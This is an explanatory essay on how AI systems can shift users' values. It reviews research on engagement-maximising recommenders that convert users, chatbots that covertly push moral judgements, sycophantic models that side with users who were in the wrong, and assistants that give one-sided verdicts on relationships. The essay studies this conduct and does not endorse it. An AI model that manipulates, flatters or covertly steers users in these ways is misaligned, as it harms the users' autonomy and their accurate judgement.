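Suppose Bob starts in his original state and each step is scored by his preferences at that moment. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, which totals 100H − 200. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three, the totals are 100 and 30, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have this kind of goal, because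 each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

Defending the system on the grounds that Bob ends up happier assumes that a point from the converted Bob is worth as much as a point from the original one. If it is worth only a tenth as much, each later step adds 10, no more than doing nothing would have added, so the system never makes up the first loss. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether scores from a person's earlier and later selves are comparable at all.

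Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts Bob if the system plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even in one step, for 100 against 10 |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist for good if he begins as one |
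| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Can push someone into a life they come to hate |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system may not affect how their preferences develop | Rules out changes for the better too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Picks clickbait that costs the user's trust later |
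| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Somebody has to choose the right version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Initial reward can lead a system to push someone into a life he hates. This fault is easy to miss because a system that scores outcomes only by today's preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues use Parfit's case of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that scores everything by his present ambition will talk him into poetry and keep him at it while he hates every day. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system he would have stayed ambitious.

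Final reward resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters or misleads a reader can earn a good rating, which may help explain sycophancy. Changing how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably help either. Bob is safe from a system that plans two steps ahead, but one that plans only a single step ahead has an incentive to show clickbait. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid this.

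Under the cautious objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone, which seems right. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same scores. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, and once energised, she scores it at 100. Many people would want the trainer to nudge her, though others would call that paternalistic. A rule based only on the scores must treat Diana and Bob alike, so if it protects Bob from the conspiracy theories, it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana.

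The two cases differ in ways the scores don't capture. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer, and she can see what it is doing and switch it off, but nobody asked Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model cannot directly express a person's views about how their own preferences should change, and suggest adding a way to do so. This would help, though Ashton and Franklin warn that a system might then influence those views as well. A designer would still have to judge whether a method of influence was honest and whether the person could refuse it, and adding up rewards cannot settle either question. Carroll and colleagues are fairly hopeful even without a perfect objective, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it, and an AI system might learn to do so acceptably too.

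### Are users' ideas becoming more alike?

Millions of people may consult the same chatbot, and its developer may train the next version on what they write. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop could cause lock-in, in which one set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, this can happen even if everybody reasons sensibly with the information they have. Each user gathers some evidence about a question and tells the chatbot what they think. The chatbot combines all the answers and reports the result to everyone. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, and so becomes overconfident. The chatbot then learns from these overconfident users, and the error grows.

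Suppose a chatbot gives weight a to the view of each of its n users, and each user gives weight b to the chatbot's view. If n × a × b is greater than 1, the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when both weights are 0.1, so fairly modest trust is enough. But people may trust a source less as it pools more voices, and they can check facts for themselves, which would weaken the feedback between users and chatbot.

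Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on contested questions from a Reddit forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose views came from theirs. On all four questions, their opinions converged near one extreme. This result may reflect how language models follow instructions more than how people change their minds.

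The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree that branches from broad topics into specific ones. They considered the messages diverse if two concepts picked at random usually sat on distant branches. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

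The site switched to a newer GPT version three times during the period covered by the data. Most other influences on what people write, such as a growing interest in politics, change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three switches.

The other results are less clear. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the change wasn't just due to different people joining. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not. The researchers call their evidence early-stage.

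Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about religion has not necessarily stopped thinking about it, and a new version may attract more questions about some tasks because it is better at them. The study also depends on WildChat's users resembling the people whose messages OpenAI trained on. It gives a reason to look for lock-in but doesn't show that lock-in is happening. An experiment that varied what a chatbot told different users over many months would be a much better test, and the companies that run chatbots are in the best position to do one.

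If there is such a loop, cleaning the training data would not be enough to stop it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) explain that a developer can filter out text written by AI, but not its effect on the people who write everything else. They don't think people will inevitably become more alike. Much depends on how many companies supply the models, how similar the models' answers are, and how often people act on the advice without checking it. A personalised assistant might also weaken the effect, since it would not give everyone the same answer.

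### Assistants that hold people to their past

Personalisation also risks keeping each user close to the values they used to have. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, July 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind model this risk mathematically. The model assumes that at any time some set of values fits social conditions best, and that this set changes. For example, values that suited a farming society may serve people badly once most of them work in factories.

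The simplest version has one user and one value, which we can picture as a position on a line. Let E be the position that best fits current conditions, V the user's actual position, and M the assistant's picture of the user. E moves at a steady speed v. The user learns from experience, which pulls V towards E at rate w, while the assistant pulls V towards M with strength α. The assistant also updates its picture, moving M towards V at rate λ. In symbols,

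rate of change of V = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M).

After a while all three move at the same speed v, with fixed distances between them. Putting v into the second equation gives V − M = v/λ, which is how far the assistant's picture trails the user. Putting this into the first equation gives v = w(E − V) − αv/λ, and therefore

E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

This is how far the user's values lag behind conditions. Tomašev and colleagues write the size of the lag as v(α + λ)/(λw), which is the same expression.

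If v = 0.01 and w = 0.1, the lag without an assistant (α = 0) is 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05 increases the lag fivefold, to 0.5. The strength of the pull matters only relative to how quickly the assistant updates, so raising λ to 0.2 reduces the lag to 0.2. If conditions stop changing, v is zero and the lag disappears, however strong the pull.

The user may not notice the problem. The assistant's picture trails the user by v/λ, which is 0.2 in this example and does not depend on α. In the model, people use an assistant less as its picture of them gets less accurate, and the probability of use is exp(−γ × distance²). With the paper's default γ of 5, the user relies on the assistant about 82 per cent of the time, whether its pull is weak or strong. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, because the assistant's picture of the user still seems accurate while both fall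 behind. Sycophancy makes the trap worse by hiding the distance. If it hides nine-tenths of the distance's effect on use, use rises to 98 per cent.

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden shock, such as a new technology or an ecological crisis, that makes many existing values obsolete. People recovered quickly if their assistants' pull on them was weak, but those under a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

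In another version of the model, institutions respond to what people value, so E is pulled towards V at a rate κ. If κ is 0.1 and the other numbers are unchanged, conditions change at half their original speed without an assistant and at a sixth with one. With the assistant, the user's lag is only about 0.08, compared with 0.1 in the first example. The lag is small mainly because the whole society has slowed down, so it isn't a sign of health. Tomašev and colleagues call this effect double stagnation.

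None of this is evidence about real people. The result that a stronger pull always does harm follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the assistant in the model only pulls its user towards the past. A real assistant might also tell people about changes they had not noticed, which would increase w. But with the numbers above, the user would need to learn five times as fast to get back to the original lag of 0.1.

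### Is there a best set of values to follow?

The model's most doubtful assumption is that people ought to hold the values at E. E stands for the values that bring people the most success under current conditions, and those values can be terrible. The assumption is often reasonable for conventions. If everyone in a country switches to driving on the right, a person who still believes in driving on the left is making a mistake.

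In 1835 a Chinese mother who left her daughter's feet unbound would have counted as badly adapted, because her daughter would have struggled to marry. Germany in 1935 rewarded people who went along with the Nazis. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant that kept pulling a German user back towards the values of 1925 would have looked harmful because of its large and growing lag, although it might have been the most decent influence in that user's life. They admit that their model does not distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that attachment to past values might protect people in some cases, such as when a society is giving up its commitment to human rights.

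This affects the remedy they propose, which they call adaptive alignment. The assistant would loosen its pull when a user's values were far from E, so that the user could catch up, and tighten it again afterwards. It would need an estimate of E, so someone would have to decide which values fit the times. Tomašev and colleagues describe the mechanism as an abstraction that would need stand-in measures in practice. Any such measure, whether income or how well a person gets on with their neighbours, would favour conformity, and would have favoured foot-binding when it was the custom.

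A simpler remedy is for the assistant to update its picture of the user more quickly, which requires no view about where the user should end up. If λ is 1, the lag in the example is 0.12, close to what it would be with no assistant. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updating could make the assistant's behaviour unstable. Such an assistant would also offer no resistance when someone changed for the worse, such as a German who was coming round to Nazism in 1935.

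## What chatbots do to moral judgement

The models of lock-in include the assumption that an assistant can change its users' values. In April 2026, two research groups reported experiments that test this on people. In both, a single session with a chatbot changed how participants judged right and wrong, and some difference remained two weeks later. The evidence for the immediate change is good, but it is less clear how much of the change lasts and whether participants changed a value or only their answer to a particular question.

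### A chatbot with a moral theory

Deontology is the rule-based view that certain acts are wrong whatever good they do, while utilitarianism is the view that an act should be judged by its consequences for everyone's well-being. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe two chatbots they built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, one to argue from rules and the other from consequences.

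The researchers first had 124 people answer 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they randomly assigned each person to one of the chatbots. Participants discussed each dilemma with it, in two or three exchanges on average, and then decided whether the act was appropriate. Two weeks after that, they answered the dilemmas again without a chatbot.

Counting how often people accept harm for a good end would be misleading, because callous people accept it too. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski described in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, harming someone would do more good than harm, so moral rules would forbid it but the consequences would justify it. In the other ten, a similar harm would achieve too little to be worth it, so it would be wrong by either standard. For example, torturing a prisoner might save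 a crowd from a bomb in a dilemma of the first kind but only prevent some vandalism in one of the second.

Let U be the probability that consequences decide a person's answer. Let D be the probability that, when consequences do not decide it, the person rejects the harm because it breaks a rule. Then the person rejects the harm with probability

U + (1 − U)D in the easy dilemmas, and

(1 − U)D in the hard ones.

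Subtracting the second from the first gives U. Dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

Suppose Anna rejects the harm in all ten easy dilemmas and in five of the ten hard ones. Her U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and her D is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Ben rejects it in five of each, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.5. Both accept harm in half the hard dilemmas, but Anna cares about both consequences and rules, while consequences make no difference to Ben. D can't be calculated for anyone whose U is exactly 1, because that would mean dividing by zero, so the researchers had to drop one such person from this study.

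The two groups began with almost identical scores. Straight after the discussions, people who had talked with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D, and those who had talked with the consequence-based one scored 0.98 higher on U. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had talked with the consequence-based chatbot would have the higher U score about 76 per cent of the time straight afterwards, and 70 per cent two weeks later. For the lessons on gender in Haryana, which took more than two years, the equivalent figure was 55 per cent.

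That comparison favours the chatbots, because the pupils in Haryana answered general questions about their attitudes, while Lyu and colleagues tested people on the same dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who remembered deciding that torture was acceptable in the case of the bomb could give the same answer two weeks later without having become more utilitarian about anything else. Lyu and colleagues conclude from the lasting effect that participants had internalised the arguments. The participants may have done so, but a final test with new dilemmas would have been much better evidence.

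### From dilemmas to policies

A second study partly addresses this objection. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to the rule-based chatbot, the consequence-based chatbot or no chatbot. After the dilemmas, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with each of 11 proposed policies and how likely they were to vote for it. The chatbots had not tried to persuade anyone about these policies.

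The dilemma scores changed much as before. Compared with people who had no chatbot, the rule-based group was 0.77 standard deviations higher on D, and the consequence-based group was 0.67 higher on U. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in D lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies and their agreement with 10 of them. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private guns and the torture of terrorists, so neither side in American politics gained. The researchers had predicted this drop in support because, they argue, people who worry about doing wrong feel safer leaving things as they are. The rise in U had no detectable effect on support for any policy, perhaps because people who care about consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be.

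These estimates are indirect, because they multiply the chatbot's effect on D by the association between D and opinions of a policy. For abortion rights, the chatbot raised D by 0.63, and each further unit of D was associated with about 0.8 points less agreement, which gives a fall of half a point. Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots but not to levels of D, so the association may have other causes. A person in the mood to say no might reject both the harmful acts and the new policies, and this would be counted as an effect of the chatbot's moral theory. Several estimates are also barely distinguishable from zero. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until an election.

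### A chatbot that pushes towards the middle

The other April experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, was closer to a covert campaign. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student on the hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. In another, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. After each rating, the participant spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again.

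For four of the scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene with the participant and tried to change their rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and it chose a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. To make someone stricter, it was told to stress considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of a role. To make someone more lenient, it was told to bring up motives and pressures. It did this mostly by asking questions, and it was told not to reveal which way it was pushing. A fair-minded friend might raise any of these considerations about the teacher, but would also mention some that pointed the other way.

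The 26 people who had rated some scenes below 5 raised those ratings from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and two weeks later the average was 4.7. Ratings above 5 fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. For the other four scenes, a different chatbot discussed neutral topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs, and average ratings hardly changed. Teng and colleagues write that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversations.

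Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, its effect is hard to distinguish from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be followed by more typical ones. Suppose a woman's settled opinion of the teacher is about 6, but her ratings vary with her mood. On a day when she gives him 8, the chatbot tries to lower the rating. Two weeks later she will probably give a rating nearer 6, even if the chatbot had no effect. The average for the neutral conversations cannot rule this out, because high ratings would drift down, low ones would drift up, and the two would cancel out.

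Teng and colleagues therefore also split the ratings from the neutral conversations at the midpoint. Within the session, neither the high nor the low ratings changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to change did. This is good evidence that regression to the mean does not explain the immediate effect. Such regression is also unlikely over five minutes, since people remember what they have just said.

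This answer is weaker for the lasting effect. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings from the neutral conversations fell, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted. But the chatbot may partly have brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway. The two sets of ratings would then end up closer together, as they did here. Comparing the whole change from the first rating to the last would better separate the two explanations. For low ratings, the difference between the two conditions over those two weeks was not significant.

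Thinking about the teacher's motives for five minutes might by itself soften a harsh first judgement. The neutral conversations also don't rule this out, because no participant discussed a scene with a chatbot that wasn't trying to sway them.

### Did anyone notice?

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and equally convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the attempt to influence them. That would be a worrying kind of manipulation, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. People can like a salesman while knowing that he is trying to influence them. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a chatbot that talks about cats and dogs. And with only 53 participants, a real difference in the ratings could fail to reach statistical significance. It would have been more informative to ask participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot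 was trying to do.

The change seems to have been narrow. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and those who now judged the teacher less harshly did not reliably want him punished less. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, not punishment, and that people decide on punishment partly on other grounds. That is reasonable, but it suggests that participants changed their judgements of particular scenes more than their standards for judging teachers or managers. Despite the paper's title, the study is better evidence about moral judgements than about values.

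Teng and colleagues also suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than persuasion by people, because an earlier experiment found that conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But the canvassers in Miami reduced prejudice for at least three months with ten-minute conversations, so the comparison depends too much on which human influence one picks.

### Suggested sentences

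An assistant can also influence people without discussing morality, by suggesting what to write next. In 2023, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model expressed opinions closer to the model's. According to Teng and colleagues, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) found that attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned people that the assistant was biased.

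One possible reason is that a writer who accepts a suggested sentence has then stated the opinion in their own name. The result gives reason to doubt that a label will solve the problem, since people who knew about the bias had a chance to correct for it and apparently did not correct enough.

### Taking the user's side

Early research on sycophancy mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but eleven AI models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also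 endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts in another collection, which included forging a supervisor's signature. GPT-4o was among the models tested, and newer ones may behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out how such answers affect people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants had an eight-turn conversation about a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who met disapproval, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 for repair. Half of the letters that participants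 wrote to the other person after sycophantic advice contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with three-quarters after critical advice.

These people may not have changed their values. A man may still believe that he should apologise after hurting a friend, but if the chatbot tells him he did nothing wrong, he will see no reason to act on that belief. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the effect.

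Giving the advice a warm, human tone did not change how much it influenced people's judgement, and neither did telling them that a person had written it. They did trust the advice more when told it came from a person. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. They also trusted it more than the critical one and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

The experiments compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people humbler. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took neutral answers as mild approval, which supports the point that giving a balanced answer about smacking is close to taking a position. The critical chatbot may also not always have been right. Some participants had probably behaved well in their real conflicts, and an apology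 was not obviously the better outcome for them. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the forum had judged the conduct wrong, although the forum's users are not representative of the public.

### What people ask of an assistant

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what the chatbot would do. Sharma and colleagues studied what happens without such instructions, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

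They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, or their value judgements or actions do not fit their own values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort her beliefs by telling her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might distort her value judgement by pressing her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. Or it might draft her public comment and misstate her position, so that she acts against her values.

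Anyone using this definition has to distinguish a distorted value judgement from a view the person has genuinely come to hold. Sharma and colleagues treat values as something each person must discover for themselves. The woman may change her mind without distortion if the assistant helps her work out how much the forest matters to her. But if she adopts the assistant's own verdict, the judgement may not be hers, even if the verdict was meant to help her. Callard made a similar distinction between helping someone with the work of changing and doing that work for them.

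The distinction is harder to apply when an assistant offers a good argument that the woman would never have thought of. She might consider it carefully and end up with new values. Her new judgement would look distorted if we compared it with her old values, but almost any successful persuasion would look fine if we used the new values instead.

Sharma and colleagues could not observe people's values in transcripts, so they measured each conversation's potential to distort value judgements. They had a language model grade this potential from none to severe. There is none if the assistant offers several perspectives and helps the user clarify their own. The potential is moderate if the user regularly asks the assistant to decide what is right, for example by asking whether they are a good person. It is severe if the user systematically hands over moral judgement, such as by saying "I only trust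 your ethical guidance". Such reliance may not be harmful, since a patient relies on a doctor in a somewhat similar way and may still get good care.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 such conversations daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

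Users typically asked for a verdict, and the assistant gave one. It called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, or told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back. These cases were less sinister than the experiments might suggest, and were more like the quarrels in Cheng and colleagues' study than like a chatbot secretly working through a list of arguments.

Such low rates depend heavily on how accurate the grading is. The model's grade was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, which leaves room for error, especially about severe cases. Suppose four conversations in 10,000 are truly severe and the model finds them all, but also wrongly marks four others as severe. It would be right 99.96 per cent of the time, but half of the conversations it marked as severe would be false alarms. The initial screening also missed roughly a tenth of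 the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Because false alarms raise the rates and missed conversations lower them, the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Regret and approval

The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, such as regret or steps taken on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no case of a distorted value judgement in this sample. They warn that this does not show there were none, because people seldom return to a chatbot to say they regret what it talked them into.

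Regret is a particularly poor way to detect a change of values, because people whose values have really changed may be grateful for the change, as some of the prisoners from Peking were. Most of the Claude users who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

Users' ratings show the same difficulty. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, even when there were signs that they had come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret. So users disliked the distortions they recognised. Only a minority of users give ratings, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer.

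This matters because developers use such preferences in training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers, on 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over someone's judgement. Picking the answers that this model scored highest did not make the behaviour much more or less common. The scoring model was therefore better than raw approval would have been.

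In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started giving ratings. All their figures concern one company's assistant, and other companies' products attract different users and behave differently.

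### Children

All the participants in the experiments of Lyu, Teng and Cheng and their colleagues seem to have been adults, with average ages from 23 to 40. Children have less settled values, so the same conversation might affect them more. In the UK, they also use chatbots more than adults do, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the figures for the previous six months as 81 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds and 64 per cent of adults. About a third of the children who used chatbots did so every day.

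Most of what children use chatbots for has little to do with morals. More than half of the children who used chatbots did so for homework or hobbies, and 9 per cent of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to. Ofcom released these figures in November 2026 alongside *Artificial Intimacy*, its work on AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. The pattern is similar in Australia, where eSafety's *Talking to machines* surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2026. It found that 78 per cent had used an AI assistant but only 8 per cent had used a companion.

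Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) points out, though, that a child may start with a homework question and end up telling the chatbot about a problem with a friend. A ten-year-old who asks whether she was wrong to tell on a classmate is asking a moral question, even if she is using an ordinary assistant. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) says that chatbots increasingly shape how people get advice and even seek companionship, and that they are especially influential for children.

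Children may also be less likely to doubt the answer. Ofcom research from May 2026 found that few children questioned the accuracy of what AI told them, according to DIGIT, a technology news site. On Hand's definition, a child who adopts a moral view simply because the chatbot seems to know everything has been indoctrinated, whatever the developer intended. But these surveys asked how children use chatbots, not what children think is right, so they cannot show how often this happens. Internet Matters says the long-term effects on children's development "remain unknown".

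### Months of ordinary use

People normally ask a chatbot about moral problems weeks apart, perhaps a sister's wedding and then a colleague's lie, and hear other opinions in between. They don't normally work through 20 dilemmas in one sitting with a chatbot committed to one moral theory. They choose when to ask, and can stop using an assistant whose advice they dislike. Many small influences might add up over a year, or they might point in different directions and cancel out.

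A rough calculation shows how little two weeks of evidence settles. In Lyu and colleagues' first study, the consequence-based group kept about 80 per cent of its increase in U after two weeks. Suppose that someone has one such conversation every fortnight, each moves them by one unit in the same direction, and they keep 80 per cent of the total from one conversation to the next. Their shift would build up towards

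1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units.

If each conversation's effect instead disappeared before the fourth week, the shift would never exceed 1.8 units. The two possibilities look the same at two weeks. The larger estimate assumes the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely.

People who ask a chatbot for moral advice every day may already have been lonelier or less sure of their own judgement, so comparing them with people who rarely use chatbots would not be enough to show what chatbots do. Sharma and colleagues mention two randomised trials of sustained use from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, which avoid this problem. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social well-being, although people in the Luettgau trial readily followed the AI's personal advice.

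## AI meant to help people reason about right and wrong

A mother who thinks smacking is wrong may still smack her son at the end of a bad day. Most people fall short of their own standards, and some philosophers think AI could help.

This is probably the strongest case for letting AI influence moral conduct. The mother already believes smacking is wrong, asks for the help and can ignore it, and she will probably be glad of it afterwards. The case is less simple if she is unsure, because an assistant that helps her think may also affect what she concludes.

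### An adviser that applies the user's own principles

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start with everyday failures, such as a shopper who cares about animals but has no time to find out how each farm keeps its hens, so he buys the eggs with the nicest picture on the box. Their proposed software would take his principles, gather relevant facts, and recommend the option that best fits his principles. If he couldn't state his principles, it would ask him about particular cases and work out rules from his answers.

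The idea for the artificial adviser comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who in 1952 described an "ideal observer" that knows every non-moral fact, has no stake in the outcome, feels no passion and is always consistent. Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas the artificial adviser bases its advice about what a person ought to do on that person's own principles.

Suppose the mother says she wants her son to grow up kind and unafraid of her. The adviser would use whatever research exists to compare smacking with the alternatives, then tell her which best serves that aim. It might also warn her when she is likely to lose her temper. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest connecting the adviser to sensors, and mention a study that linked low blood sugar to aggression between spouses.

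Suppose a father says that children owe their parents obedience and that pain is the proper way to teach it. The same software would help him smack his children more effectively. Giubilini and Savulescu foresee this problem and propose "moral filters" that would stop the adviser from recommending acts such as killing or stealing. A panel of experts would help set these filters. A Swedish panel would probably filter out smacking too, but a panel in a country where most parents smack might not, so the advice the father gets about smacking would depend more on the experts' filter than on his own principles.

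They also argue that surprising advice can make people reconsider. The adviser may tell someone who says he wants to do as much good as possible that he should give away most of his income. He might then give a third, or decide he doesn't hold that principle after all. Philosophers call this process of adjusting principles and judgements to fit each other reflective equilibrium. It works when people dislike what their principles imply, but the father would see nothing odd in advice to smack. So the adviser is most likely to entrench the bad principles that feel natural to the people who hold them.

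Giubilini and Savulescu hope later versions might suggest other values and perhaps even act as a "persuader". That could help the father's son. But it would no longer be enough to defend the software by saying that it only applies the user's own principles.

Current chatbots also lack the consistency the proposal requires. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically the same. A parent who asks whether to stop smacking their child, and then whether to carry on, might get a "no" both times. Newer models may do better, and anyone can check by asking the question both ways.

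### An assistant that asks questions

*Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) objects that the adviser leaves its user too passive. She only has to accept or reject its advice, so if the software stopped working, she might judge no better than before. The adviser also gives her little reason to question the values she started with.

They propose an assistant that mostly asks questions, as Socrates did. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant checks whether the facts support her view, her terms are clear and her argument is valid. It tells her how her view compares with ethical theories and common opinion, and warns her if she is too tired or hungry to decide well. Once she has decided, it helps her act.

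If the mother says that smacking teaches respect, the assistant might ask what she means by respect, and whether a frightened child is showing it. It might also ask whether she would let a teacher smack her child. If she decides to stop, it could help her plan for the next tantrum, as the Swedish clinics did.

According to an undated Nautilus interview, nobody had developed the assistant commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara about it. Lara and Deckers describe simpler teaching programs that worked similarly. One concerned Dax Cowart, a real patient with terrible burns who wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time the program prompted them to say whether the doctors should let him die, then presented another perspective.

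Lara (2021) argues in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that AI can improve people's morals more effectively than human teaching only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves. Asking questions seems well suited to this, but whoever writes the questions can steer the answers. A parent deciding whether to hit a child could fairly be asked "How did you feel when your father hit you?" or "How will he learn not to run into the road?", and the two questions push toward opposite answers. The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment changed people's moral ratings mainly by asking questions while concealing its aim. People may notice this kind of pressure less easily than open advice.

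Lara and Deckers want the assistant to have no built-in values, but their design includes at least one, because it presses people to be consistent. They argue elsewhere in the paper that someone who rejects consistency makes no logical error, so favouring it is a value judgement, though a reasonable one. Consistency also leaves many moral questions unanswered. A father who smacks his son but not his daughter could become consistent by smacking both or neither.

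The comparison with common opinion is more worrying. One sample question is whether the user knows that a value is "not a common value". When foot-binding was common in China, such a question might have discouraged a mother from sparing her daughter.

Human teachers choose their questions too, and a user can ask the assistant for the hardest question against each side. She also has to supply the answers herself, which gives her more chance to notice a bad argument than a verdict would. Developers could test for hidden steering by giving the assistant to people with opposite views and checking whether it challenges both groups equally hard. These are good safeguards, but users and developers have to use them.

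### A mediator between people who disagree

The child's parents may disagree about smacking. An adviser that served only one of them might make the quarrel worse, whereas a mediator could look for something both accept.

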